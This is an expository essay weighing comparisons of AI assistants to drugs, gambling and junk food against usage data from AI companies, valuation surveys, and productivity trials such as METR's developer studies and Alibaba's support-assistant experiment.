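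Comparing AI to alcohol instead would still imply serious harm. Most drinkers never become dependent, but the British panel that scored drug harms put alcohol above crack overall, largely because so many people drink. AI has more than a billion users, so a similar risk to each user could also add up to a large total harm.

The argument that AI is more like a prescription stimulant comes partly from people who like its effect. Merritt, who has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), calls AI "Adderall" as praise. After twenty years of hardly writing, Merritt dictated ideas on dog walks, had a model organize them and ask questions, and finished an 81,000-word manuscript, which is a real result whatever its quality. Productive sessions ended in a mild "crash" of fatigue and flatness.

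Price argues in *AI inverts ADHD* that the comparison is backwards, because stimulant medication helps the brain's own systems for planning and self-control work, while AI bypasses them. Someone whose problem is having too many ideas then gets more of them, each developed just far enough to feel worthwhile. Willison quotes David Wilson, the developer with more than sixteen unplanned projects, calling the technology a "thermonuclear ADHD amplifier". The same tool could easily be good for Merritt, who needed help getting ideas out, and bad for Wilson, who needed help leaving them alone.

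For people without a diagnosis, the comparison to stimulants implies less benefit than it seems to. According to Scientific American's *The Problem with Artificial Willpower*, the evidence that these drugs improve the thinking of people who take them without a prescription is mixed at best. The article also discusses the worry that such drugs make people interested in work that would otherwise seem meaningless. An AI assistant, by contrast, can produce a report whether or not its user is interested in it.

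The comparison with gambling fits coding agents better than it fits ordinary questions and answers. A modern slot machine can take 20 cents, pay back 15 and play a celebratory tune, so the player feels like a winner while losing 5 cents. Thomas thinks getting a lot of code quickly can have the same effect, because users may not discover until weeks later that it is buggy or that they can't modify it. She quotes the developer Armin Ronacher, who spent two months prompting Claude excessively, lost sleep and built many tools he hardly used. She adds that people have less control than they think when they choose among options an agent offers.

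Commenters on Frontpage replied that it isn't gambling if you win most of the time. One suggested poker, where skill affects the result but many players are still gambling. Poker is a better comparison than a slot machine, whose owner sets the odds so that players lose on average. A programmer with good tests and a suitable task can come out well ahead, though a beginner using the same model may lose steadily.

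Kent McClelland, a retired sociologist, thinks junk food is a better comparison. His *AI is an Ultra-Processed Communication Product* (2026) lists similarities such as secret ingredients, a few dominant companies, bland results and the loss of drudgery that would have taught the user something. He says makers can "sweeten" companion chatbots with flattery, as food companies add sugar. A research participant in Data & Society's *Social Snacks* also compared companions to junk food. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that vulnerable users call their companions addictive and irreplaceable, but also that socially anxious people can use them to practise conversation. McClelland grants that convenience foods fill a need and that AI's long-term effects are unknown, so his comparison mostly suggests what to look for and doesn't establish harm.

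### Earlier technologies with the same label

The journalist Marie Winn called television "the plug-in drug" in her 1977 book of that name, which she wrote to help parents control viewing. She objected to the medium whatever was on it, and compared parents who campaigned for better programmes to people who treat alcoholism by replacing cheap whiskey with Chivas Regal. Ten years later she was promoting weeks without television, according to Publishers Weekly's *Unplugging the Plug-In Drug*. The book's 2002 edition added computers and video games.

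*Television and Children* (Kohn, 1998), written in 1990 and 1991, reviewed more than a hundred studies and found very little cause for alarm in television viewing itself. The most useful studies followed places that were getting television for the first time. In England in the 1950s, children read fewer books when television arrived, but their reading recovered within about three years. In South Africa, which had no television until 1976, researchers followed more than 2,000 children and found that reading for pleasure fell by about three minutes a day. Kohn also describes an early study in which young viewers went to Sunday school less often than other children. The researchers had questioned the children before television came, and the difference already existed, because less religious families were more likely to buy a set.

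The evidence mostly went against Winn's broad claim, but it didn't rule out all the concerns behind it. Kohn concedes that violent programmes may make some children more aggressive. The studies of towns that had recently got television also mostly tested what it replaced, not whether anyone was addicted to it.

In 2016 the psychotherapist Nicholas Kardaras made a stronger claim about games and screens, which Ask Bob Rankin's *Is Digital Heroin Addicting Children?* summarizes by likening hours of Minecraft to a syringe of heroin. In *Generation Z*, Kardaras describes a 13-year-old girl who twice attacked her parents after they took away her laptop and access to social media, and who needed emergency psychiatric care. Such a case can show how bad things get in one family, but a therapist who runs a rehabilitation centre will see the worst cases and few of the others. The World Health Organization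 has since recognized gaming disorder, a lasting loss of control over gaming that seriously disrupts a person's life, so Kardaras was right that some players need treatment. But most players don't have the disorder, and Minecraft carries no risk comparable to a heroin overdose.

In his 2022 book *Digital Madness*, he widened the argument from children to society as a whole. Kirkus Reviews summarized his view as saying that social media and games can be as addictive and toxic as any chemical. Others compared social media to tobacco, and in 2024 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, called for a warning label on it like the one on cigarettes. The evidence is disputed. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population, though the committee took harm to some of them seriously. Tobacco kills up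 to half of the users who don't quit, so on present evidence the tobacco comparison fits social media's sales methods better than its medical risk.

The label thus has a poor record, but it would be a mistake to infer that AI is safe. Suppose that critics call every new medium a drug. An alarm should change our minds by this rule:

odds of harm after the alarm = odds before × P(alarm if harmful) / P(alarm if harmless)

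If every new product causes alarm, the probability of alarm is 1 whether or not the product is harmful, so the alarm doesn't change the odds of harm. The record of past alarms is therefore a reason to ignore the slogan, but not to ignore evidence about the new product. Earlier media are also a chosen sample. Someone who picked asbestos, leaded petrol and prescription opioids instead would find a history of false reassurance. Third Bit's *Cognitive Pollution* (2026) is by a programmer whose brother died of a cancer caused by asbestos, decades after cleaning up at a sawmill as a teenager.

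Unlike television, chatbots also reply and adapt to what a user tells them. The old studies are still useful for their method. Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that we can measure a chatbot's harm only against what its use replaces. Television mostly replaced time spent on films, radio and sitting around. A companion chatbot that replaces an evening alone could have quite different effects from one that replaces an evening with friends.

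### What each comparison recommends

The choice of label matters in practice because each one comes with a remedy.

| If AI is like… | The usual remedy | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine, or a gateway drug | Abstinence | Light use tends to become harmful use, and people can refuse |
| Alcohol | Moderation and education | Most people can keep to a moderate amount |
| Prescription stimulants | The right dose for the right person | Someone can tell who benefits, and checks |
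| Gambling | Limits on time and money | People lose track while they are playing |
| Junk food | Rules about ingredients and labels | Companies can make a less habit-forming product |
| A plugin | Leaving the choice to the worker | The worker can recognize bad output |

Abstinence is the clearest rule but the least realistic. *AI is the latest addiction*, a student column in The Fordham Observer, calls even Zoom's meeting summaries a gateway drug and advises avoiding AI whenever possible. Jackson says she did some of her best work while living "AI sober". That can suit a writer who works alone, but Navarro had managed something close to it until her job made it impossible. Third Bit predicts that "just don't use it" will work about as well as "just don't fly". The same post describes a dying man whose last months were bearable only because of opioids, and its writer would fight both banning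 those drugs and completely deregulating them.

Arguments about moderation have mostly focused on schools. Aniefuna (2025), in *Prohibition Didn't Stop Alcohol Use. Will It Work With AI?*, talked with 17 teachers and recommends harm reduction, which means accepting that students will use chatbots and teaching them to do it more safely. Some of the teachers' schools had blocked chatbots, and the participants soon found ways around the block. This is decent evidence that people can get around blocks, but the project didn't test whether teaching safer use would reduce harm. A columnist in Civil Beat (2026) also wants harm reduction, modeled on needle exchanges, but doesn't accept that students will fall behind without early practice, because companies make the tools as easy to use as possible.

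Some adults moderate their own use. In *Escaping the LLM Coding Rat Race*, Stannard describes giving up nearly all leisure except time with his children to keep his coding agents busy. He got some great results, then decided that the fear of falling behind was nonsense. Others may need someone else to set a limit. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, first capped teenagers at two hours a day and then phased out open-ended chat for them.

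Product rules can do more with chatbots than with cocaine, because a company can make a chatbot less flattering for all its users in one update, while nobody can alter the cocaine molecule and still sell cocaine. Warning labels, which Kardaras wanted on phones and computers according to O'Dwyer's (2016), don't change the product. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from a technology policy think tank in Washington, opposes warning labels, time limits and bans for minors, along with the "addiction" narrative and the "scapegoating" of sycophancy. It still recommends parental controls and rules for conversations in which a child is suicidal, neither of which depends on calling the product a drug.

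Lawmakers may have to decide whether to regulate chatbots before the evidence is complete. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) weighs the risk of untested rules against the risk of waiting, and uses social media as its example of waiting too long.

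## What people use AI assistants for, and what the tools are worth to them

Several companies that run AI assistants have published counts, from their own records, of what people use them for. If people used an assistant mainly for the feeling it gives them, their conversations should include a lot of small talk, games and companionship.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known count of what people use ChatGPT for. It covers the period from the launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, classified a representative sample of conversations, which OpenAI puts at 1.5 million. They used a language model to label each message with one of 24 topics, with up to ten earlier messages as context.

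| Topic | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring, how-to advice and health | 28.3% |
| Writing, editing and translation | 28.1% |
| Seeking information | 21.3% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Games and role play | 0.4% |

The figure for games comes from a United Nations University summary of the study. A Harvard Business Review article named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, but it relied on a count of posts on forums such as Reddit, where people are more likely to write about a moving conversation with a chatbot than about having it reword an email.

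ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion messages a day, so even 1.9 percent is close to 48 million. We can't tell from a share of messages how many people are involved, since a few users may send most of the personal ones.

Messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent of the total to more than 70 percent, mostly because existing users changed what they used the assistant for. These messages include homework, recipes and questions about a rash, so the growth doesn't in itself show a move towards pleasure.

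### More expression, usually with a request attached

A growing share of ChatGPT messages neither asks for information nor requests a task, a trend that favours the critics. OpenAI's researchers classed these messages as "expressing", a catch-all that includes a plain thank-you. They made up 11 percent of messages in the 2025 study. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) gives 18.1 percent in OpenAI's later global figures.

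In a separate study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves rose from a few percent to about a fifth. The researchers also compared 449 users' first three active months with their last three, and found that this share rose for 81 percent of them, by 13.7 percentage points on average.

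One of the researchers then read 400 of these conversations. Nearly all contained a request for information, advice or a task, and very few consisted only of emotion. A Nigerian user, for example, had paid a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying, and wanted to know what to do. Someone in that position is upset and also needs advice, but a single label would record only one of these. Nobody checked the researcher's judgments, and the people who donated the conversations do small paid jobs online, so the result may not hold for everyone. Still, it is some of the best evidence available on what "expressing" means, and it suggests that a rise in emotional language needn't mean people are using assistants more just to express emotion.

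Ma and colleagues report a contrary result from 37,845 Australian conversations in WildChat, a public collection of logs from people who got free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing them. Self-expression generally accounted for less than 10 percent of conversations through most of 2023 and 2024, then reached 60 percent in June 2025. Because the logs come from volunteers on an unusual free service, a change in who used it could also have produced that jump. The greetings and small talk in the collection averaged barely more than one exchange, which hardly suggests that people were absorbed in them.

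### Google, Anthropic and Microsoft

Google published its own study, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, in July 2026. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) sorted 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April by the categories the US government uses to survey how Americans spend their time. About 86.5 percent fell outside work. Socializing, relaxing and leisure was the largest category, at 26.4 percent, followed by education at 20.7 percent and household activities at 11 percent.

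The quarter of chats classed as leisure gives the critics little support, because the categories go by subject. A question about which film to watch counts as leisure, though the answer may take only ten seconds. The researchers also compared American chats with the time Americans spend on each activity. Leisure had about the same share of both, while dealings with government had almost twenty times as large a share of the chats as of people's time. People turn to the assistant disproportionately for chores that they find difficult, as one would expect with a tool.

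For the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, sorted conversations by what they produced for the user. Its classifier found some kind of output in 93 percent of them. Explanations were the most common at 17 percent, followed by documents and reports at 15 percent and guidance at 11 percent. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Personal use rose from around 35 percent on weekdays to just under half at weekends, when more people asked for emotional support, medical information and investment advice.

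The timing of requests also follows people's tasks, which a craving for the assistant itself would not explain. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On the day before the US tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply after the deadline.

Microsoft's figures give the least support to the idea that people use assistants for the feeling. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers about 5.5 million sessions with Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft builds into its office software. Looking up information and refining text made up almost 60 percent of requests in February 2026, and informal exchange and entertainment just over 2 percent. These figures are also the least surprising, because employers pay for the accounts and few people would use them to flirt with a chatbot.

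All four companies sell the product they are describing, and outsiders can't recheck the private conversations. The donated histories are a partial check, and they also show that personal use is the largest category and that users ask for something in most conversations. The bigger problem is that the counts leave out some products. None of them covers companion chatbots such as Character.AI, whose users come for the relationship. The ChatGPT figures in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) exclude its coding agent, Codex, and Google's figures exclude its coding agent too. So the counts largely miss people attached to a companion and programmers who can't stop prompting, two groups that worry critics most.

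The data also record what people use an assistant for, but not why. Someone who stays up until 3 a.m. for the thrill of watching an agent build a game is counted as doing computer programming. The counts do rule out the broad version of the claim, that most people open an assistant to be entertained, flattered or kept company.

### How many people use assistants, and why they say they do

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT by August 2026. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reports that the Gemini app passed a billion monthly users that same month. Many people use both, so adding the two figures would overcount users.

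At least until recently, most workers used AI lightly or not at all. Counts and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which 40 percent of US employees said in 2025 that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, twice the share in 2023. Only 8 percent used it daily.

Google and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 21,000 people in 21 countries in late 2025. *Learners and educators are AI's new "super users"*, by Gomes, reports that 74 percent of AI users said they used it to learn something new or understand something complex. Entertainment had been the top reason in earlier years. The exact figure deserves some suspicion, because Gomes is a Google executive in charge of learning products and learning is a more respectable answer than passing the time. People also don't always know what draws them, as the cocaine users with the two buttons showed. Still, the answers roughly match ChatGPT's logs,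 where tutoring alone accounts for about a tenth of messages.

People also use the tools more over time. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that six months after signing up, users were sending 50 percent more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The increase in messages could resemble tolerance, where a drug user needs a larger dose for the same effect, or people could be using the tools for more things, such as drafting letters as well as finding recipes. The task count can't settle which, because it includes every kind of task a person has ever tried and so can never fall. It would be more useful to know whether people need more messages than before to finish the same task.

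### Use that nobody chose

Some people use AI because their employer requires it. The consultant Nik Suresh collects stories of this in Ludicity's July 2026 essay *AI Mania Is Eviscerating Global Decision-Making*. Some companies rank staff on a "token leaderboard", where people place higher the more text their AI tools process. Some engineers respond by setting a model to prompt itself in a loop while they watch Netflix. Others do the work by hand and tell their managers that Claude did it. One engineer, who writes "I hate this shit so much," has the AI rewrite a whole codebase in another programming language and then ignores the result.

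These anecdotes are anonymous and come from someone whose firm sells alternatives to what they describe. Willison, who enjoyed the essay, calls them "spicy". We can't tell from them how common such mandates are. Better evidence that employers matter comes from research by Alexander Bick and others, cited by Iscenko and colleagues, in which encouragement from the firm was the biggest predictor of AI adoption. Encouragement is milder than a quota, but it still means that much workplace use began with someone other than the user.

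Required use is nearly the opposite of craving. People with a craving keep using when others want them to stop, and may hide how much they use, whereas Suresh's engineers want to stop and pretend to use more than they do. If the company took down the leaderboard, their use would immediately drop sharply. A mandate can harm people, but required use isn't evidence that the tool is pleasant or hard to quit. Mandates also make overall usage figures unreliable, because the figures don't distinguish tokens an engineer used to keep a job from tokens that solved a problem.

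The nearest thing to craving in the essay is among buyers who hadn't yet used the product. Suresh's team showed some lukewarm clients a chatbot that answers questions about a company's data, and warned them that it wouldn't do what they wanted. They all wanted to buy it immediately. The team turned the money down and stopped giving the demonstration.

### The price of giving it up

Economists usually judge what a product is worth to people by what they pay for it, but this doesn't work when the product is free. They can instead ask how much money a person would accept to go without it for a while. Someone who would give up a free assistant for a month for $50 but no less gets about $50 of value from it each month.

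Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used this method in a survey of American adults, which they described in a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*. Users wanted $98 on average to give up generative AI for a month. Multiplying that by twelve months and about 82 million users gives roughly $97 billion for 2024. Stanford's 2026 AI Index report put the annual value at $172 billion and reported that the value to the median user had tripled in a year.

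Iscenko and colleagues estimate that if AI saved people 30 minutes a week on household tasks, the time would be worth about $100 billion a year to American households. They didn't measure whether AI saves that much time.

The survey figures are evidence that users see assistants as more than toys. They are weak evidence against the drug comparison, because a heavy smoker would also ask for a lot of money to go a month without cigarettes. The price someone asks measures how much they want the product now. It includes the value of finished work and any dread of going without, but it reflects later harm only if the person knows about the harm and cares about it when answering. Some programmers have turned down paid trials that would make them work without AI, which could likewise reflect the tool's value to them, dread of going without it, or both.

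People can demand a high price to give up AI even when they don't crave it and would all be better off without it. Suppose the promotion that the two colleagues are competing for is worth $1,000 to each, and using AI costs each of them $100 later on. If both use it, each has an even chance of the promotion and can expect $400 after the later cost. Anyone who quit alone would lose the promotion for certain, so each would ask $400 to quit. An economist adding up these answers would value AI at $800. Yet if both quit, each could expect $500, so each would pay up to $100 to arrange it.

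Now suppose that AI also lets each colleague do $300 of useful work and keep the proceeds. The payment each would need to quit alone rises to $700, and each would want $200 to agree that both quit. In both cases, the colleagues would answer the usual survey question with a large positive amount, although they would be better off without AI in the first case and worse off without it in the second.

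### Telling value from a trap

Two experiments on social media show how to overcome this problem. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song designed one of them, *Digital Addiction* (2022), to look for self-control problems. They recruited about 2,000 Americans with Android phones and recorded their use of social media and a few similar apps. They paid some participants to cut down for about three weeks. Use fell while the payments lasted and stayed somewhat lower afterwards. This is a sign of habit, because using less today made people want less later.

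The other half of the experiment matters more, because habits can be harmless. The researchers let some participants set daily limits on their own future use, with no financial incentive. A person who is happy with their use has no reason to do this, but these participants set limits and their use fell by about 16 percent. The researchers fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. By that estimate, most social media use is not a self-control failure, even on apps that people often call addictive.

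For their 2023 working paper *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth asked more than a thousand American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave a platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the students were asked about everyone at their university leaving, themselves included, they were willing on average to pay for it to happen, $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram. Much of the money they wanted in the first case was compensation for being the only one missing.

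Neither experiment seems to have been run in full on AI assistants, though both could be with some changes. Screen time is a poor measure of use for a coding agent that works while its user sleeps, so the first experiment would have to record prompts and when people send them. It should also let people set separate limits for work and for evenings, since a programmer might want to block the agent after eleven at night but not at ten in the morning. The critics' case would be stronger if many users chose tight limits and kept to them. Low demand for limits would support the defenders, but less strongly, because Allcott and his colleagues also found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems.

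The second experiment would suit students on one course or programmers in one company. If the critics are right about rivals, these people would ask a high price to give up AI alone and would pay for everyone to give it up together. If they still asked a high price when everyone else was quitting, the assistant would be giving them something besides an advantage over each other. This test would also miss some harm, because people who don't know that a skill is fading won't include that loss in their price.

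The usage studies suggest where a trap of this kind is likely. A student marked on a curve has reason to care whether classmates use ChatGPT, and so does a consultant bidding against others. Someone translating a letter from Urdu, or asking what a new prescription does, gets the same help whether or not the neighbours have it. Uses like these make up a large part of conversations outside work, and fear of falling behind can't explain a high price in these cases.

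## Whether the gains are real or only felt

People may ask a high price to give up something that barely helps them if they believe it works. Felt benefit is how much a user believes a tool or drug helped, while measured benefit is how much it helped as measured by time, quality or health. The two can differ greatly for performance drugs.

### Trying harder on stimulants

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave "smart drugs" to 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 35. Over four sessions at least a week apart, each volunteer took 30 mg of methylphenidate (the drug in Ritalin), 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil and a placebo, one per session. The capsules looked identical, and the volunteers didn't know which one they were taking. Ninety minutes after each capsule, they started on eight puzzles, attempting each one twice.

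The puzzles were versions of the knapsack problem. The player sees 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and has to pick the most valuable set within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, and the items are a 6 kg one worth $12 and two 5 kg ones worth $9 each. The 6 kg item has the highest value per kilo, but taking it leaves no room for the other two, which are worth $18 together. Twelve items have 4,096 possible combinations, so a player needs a systematic way to search them.

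The drugs made people try harder. Compared with placebo, people on methylphenidate spent about 29 seconds longer on a puzzle and moved items in or out of the knapsack 6.1 more times. On dextroamphetamine, they spent about 19 seconds longer and made 7.2 more moves. The increases on modafinil were smaller and could have been due to chance. But on all three drugs, each move added less value on average, and people's first full knapsack had less in common with the best one. They seem to have searched more randomly.

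The extra effort did not improve people's results. They found the best solution about half the time, with no significant difference between the drugs and the placebo, and the average value of their knapsacks was slightly lower on the drugs. People who made better moves than average on the placebo tended to make worse moves than average on the drugs, and vice versa. The participants took single, fairly high doses and had never taken psychiatric medication before, so the result is weak evidence about patients with a regular prescription.

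Bowman and colleagues don't report whether the volunteers thought the drugs had helped, but other researchers have studied this. In *Enhancement stimulants*, Ilieva and Farah (2013) describe their own placebo-controlled trial of Adderall, which found no effect on any of its many tests of memory, creativity, intelligence and self-control. The participants still felt that the drug had made them perform better, according to *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement*. *Neurocognitive, Autonomic, and Mood Effects of Adderall*, a pilot study of 13 students, found small, mixed effects on thinking and large effects on mood. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* found that the drug improved people's sense of wellbeing but not their test results, though many had near-perfect scores on the attention tests, leaving little room to improve.

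Ilieva and Farah also surveyed 40 students without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who had taken such drugs to study. The students rated the effect on 14 abilities from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no effect. Attention scored 6.3, and energy, alertness and motivation scored almost as high. The researchers suggest that much of the benefit is in motivation, which laboratory tests miss because participants have already agreed to sit through them, whereas a student at home can watch television instead. One Adderall user told an interviewer in another study that "on it, I don't mind doing work". If that explanation is right, users are right that the drug helps them finish an essay but wrong that it makes them cleverer. The survey didn't check anyone's grades, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

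### Slower with AI in early 2025

The best-known evidence of a similar gap with AI comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

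They expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, but it took them 19 percent longer. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut it by 20 percent. For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand, these figures work out as follows:

| | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 |
| With AI, as the programmers forecast | 76 |
| With AI, as economists forecast | 61 |
| With AI, as machine learning experts forecast | 62 |
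| With AI, in fact | 119 |
| With AI, as the programmers believed afterwards | 80 |

The forecast was wrong by 43 minutes, and after weeks of experience the estimate was only four minutes closer. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent, but even a 2 percent slowdown is far from a 20 percent time saving.

The programmers had recorded the task times themselves, so they knew how long the work had taken, but they couldn't know how long the same task would have taken the other way. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would be long, with or without AI, but they misjudged the difference AI made.

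This fits Glyph's distrust of users' reports, but it fits less well with the idea that the tool impairs judgment. The programmers made most of their error before they started, and the outside experts, who weren't doing the tasks, made a bigger one. High expectations could explain much of the error. Some of the programmers also found the work easier with AI, which may have made it feel quicker. The stimulants in the knapsack experiment, by contrast, made people put in more effort.

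The researchers suspected that AI did badly partly because these programmers knew their projects so well. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. The researchers said that people starting small projects or working on unfamiliar code might save a lot of time. The models tested are now several generations old, so the slowdown is out of date, but the mistake about it is still instructive.

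### Programmers who wouldn't work without AI

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). With AI, the returning programmers took 18 percent less time and the new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9 percent slowdown, so the trial alone doesn't show that AI made programmers faster.

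METR thinks AI probably helped more than these figures suggest. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI cuts six of them to 96 minutes and the other four to 20, saving 34 percent of the total time. If the programmer leaves the four tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving will be 4 percent.

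The refusals show only that programmers expect AI to help, and programmers in the first trial believed in a saving that didn't exist. Critics could reasonably read the refusals as dependence. One programmer said that doing too much without AI felt like "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. Another avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. If that estimate is right, METR was offering $50 an hour for 18 hours of needless work, which a programmer could turn down without craving AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably put some people off.

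A useful test would measure how the same people work after a month without AI. If they return to their old speed and no longer mind working without it, they have given up something useful. If they remain slower than they were before they first used AI, it has reduced their ability. METR's trial couldn't test this because participants switched between working with and without AI from task to task.

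In May, METR (2026) also published a survey of 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, they gave median answers of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value differ because people take on jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. If someone uses AI to build a chart in an hour that would have taken a week, they haven't saved a week unless the chart was worth a week's work. METR (2026) also estimated from Claude Code transcripts that seven of its own staff finished the tasks they gave Claude Code 1.5 to 13 times as fast. For a similar reason, it treated those figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain.

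The survey answers probably overstate the gains. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

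### When someone else counts the output

Customer support is a good place to measure gains because companies already record every chat. A study by Brynjolfsson and others found that an AI assistant raised support workers' productivity by 14 to 15 percent on average and by 34 percent for novices, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026).

The Chinese online retailer Alibaba ran a larger trial in early 2024, which Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generative AI in Action*. The company randomly gave about half of 5,940 recently hired support workers an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Workers with the assistant identified problems 8.2 percent faster, but chats, which averaged nearly eight minutes, got only about six seconds shorter. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale.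 Workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, so the effect in those chats must have been larger.

In this trial, Alibaba's customers felt slightly better served, but the company hadn't solved more of their problems. They came back with the same problem within three days just as often as before.

The fifth of workers with the best ratings beforehand did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers returned for help. The strongest performers also lost most in the knapsack experiment, but probably for a different reason. The best support workers seem to have spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly, while the stimulant users searched more randomly. In both cases, an average would hide the fact that the product made some people perform worse.

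*Agentic Delegation* reports that an experiment by Noy and Zhang found large time savings in writing, mostly for less skilled writers. Ni and colleagues add that the quality of the writing also improved.

Early results for programming were more mixed. Programmers with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, finished one exercise 56 percent faster, but Becker and colleagues object that the exercise was to write a very basic web server, a kind of program the model had probably seen often in training. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a trial with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Productivity rose by 26 percent on average, but senior programmers who knew their code gained little or nothing. That agrees fairly well with METR's first trial.

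Coding agents are newer and do far more of the programming work. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's use of two of them, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, from January to April 2026. Engineers who started using an agent had 24 percent more pull requests (sets of changes proposed for a shared program) merged than they would have otherwise, with a margin of error from about 14 to 34 percent.

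The engineers chose whether to use the tools, so this wasn't a randomized trial. The researchers used the output of engineers who never used either tool to estimate what the users would have produced without agents. As a check, they repeated the calculation with a false starting date in October 2025 and found almost no effect, as expected if the method works.

If the gain were like a drug high, it might wear off. At Microsoft the gain was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a drop that could be due to chance. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found something closer to tolerance in 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor. The projects sped up at first and their code became more complex, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that the extra speed was gone by the third month. A likely reason is that complex code is harder to change. Murphy-Hill and colleagues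 suggest two other reasons: Cursor was an older tool, and less keen users may have joined the projects' early adopters.

Pull requests are a rough measure of useful work, since an engineer can split one change into three, and a poor change may leave colleagues with more to fix. Counting lines of code would be worse. In METR's first trial, programmers with AI wrote 47 percent more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, yet they took longer to finish. The Microsoft figures also come from Microsoft employees, and the company owns GitHub. Still, the figures are decent evidence of a gain, and they don't depend on how engineers say they feel.

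### What agents can do and what users gain

Other tests measure what agents can do on their own. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects, and agents have improved a lot since.

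Even a much higher score wouldn't show how much time a user saves, because somebody still has to explain the job and check the result. Glyph's formula assumes that the user keeps prompting until an attempt succeeds. If the user instead tries an agent once and does the whole project by hand when it fails, the expected time is:

explaining time + checking time + (chance of failure × time by hand)

A user could do a project alone in ten hours, or spend half an hour explaining it to an agent and an hour checking the result, then do the project themselves if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 40 percent of the time, the user can expect to spend 7.5 hours, a saving of a quarter. At the 2.5 percent success rate of October 2025, the expected time would have been 11.3 hours, longer than working alone. If checking takes four hours, the user loses a little time even at a 40 percent success rate.

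The calculation underestimates the time saved because it ignores that people can choose tasks that suit the agent and can often repair a failed attempt. It also assumes that users notice every failure, which pushes the estimate too high. Even when the agent does save time, users may not get to keep it, since an employee who finishes early may be given more work or find more to do.

### Tired after a productive day

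Ranganathan and Ye studied a technology company and published their findings in Harvard Business Review in 2026. People there took on jobs that would once have been someone else's, and they sent prompts over lunch and in the evening, often without anyone asking them to. Ye, a doctoral student, explained the method to Laura Counts of the University of California, Berkeley. Ye regularly visited the company, watched people work, sat in on meetings and did more than 40 interviews.

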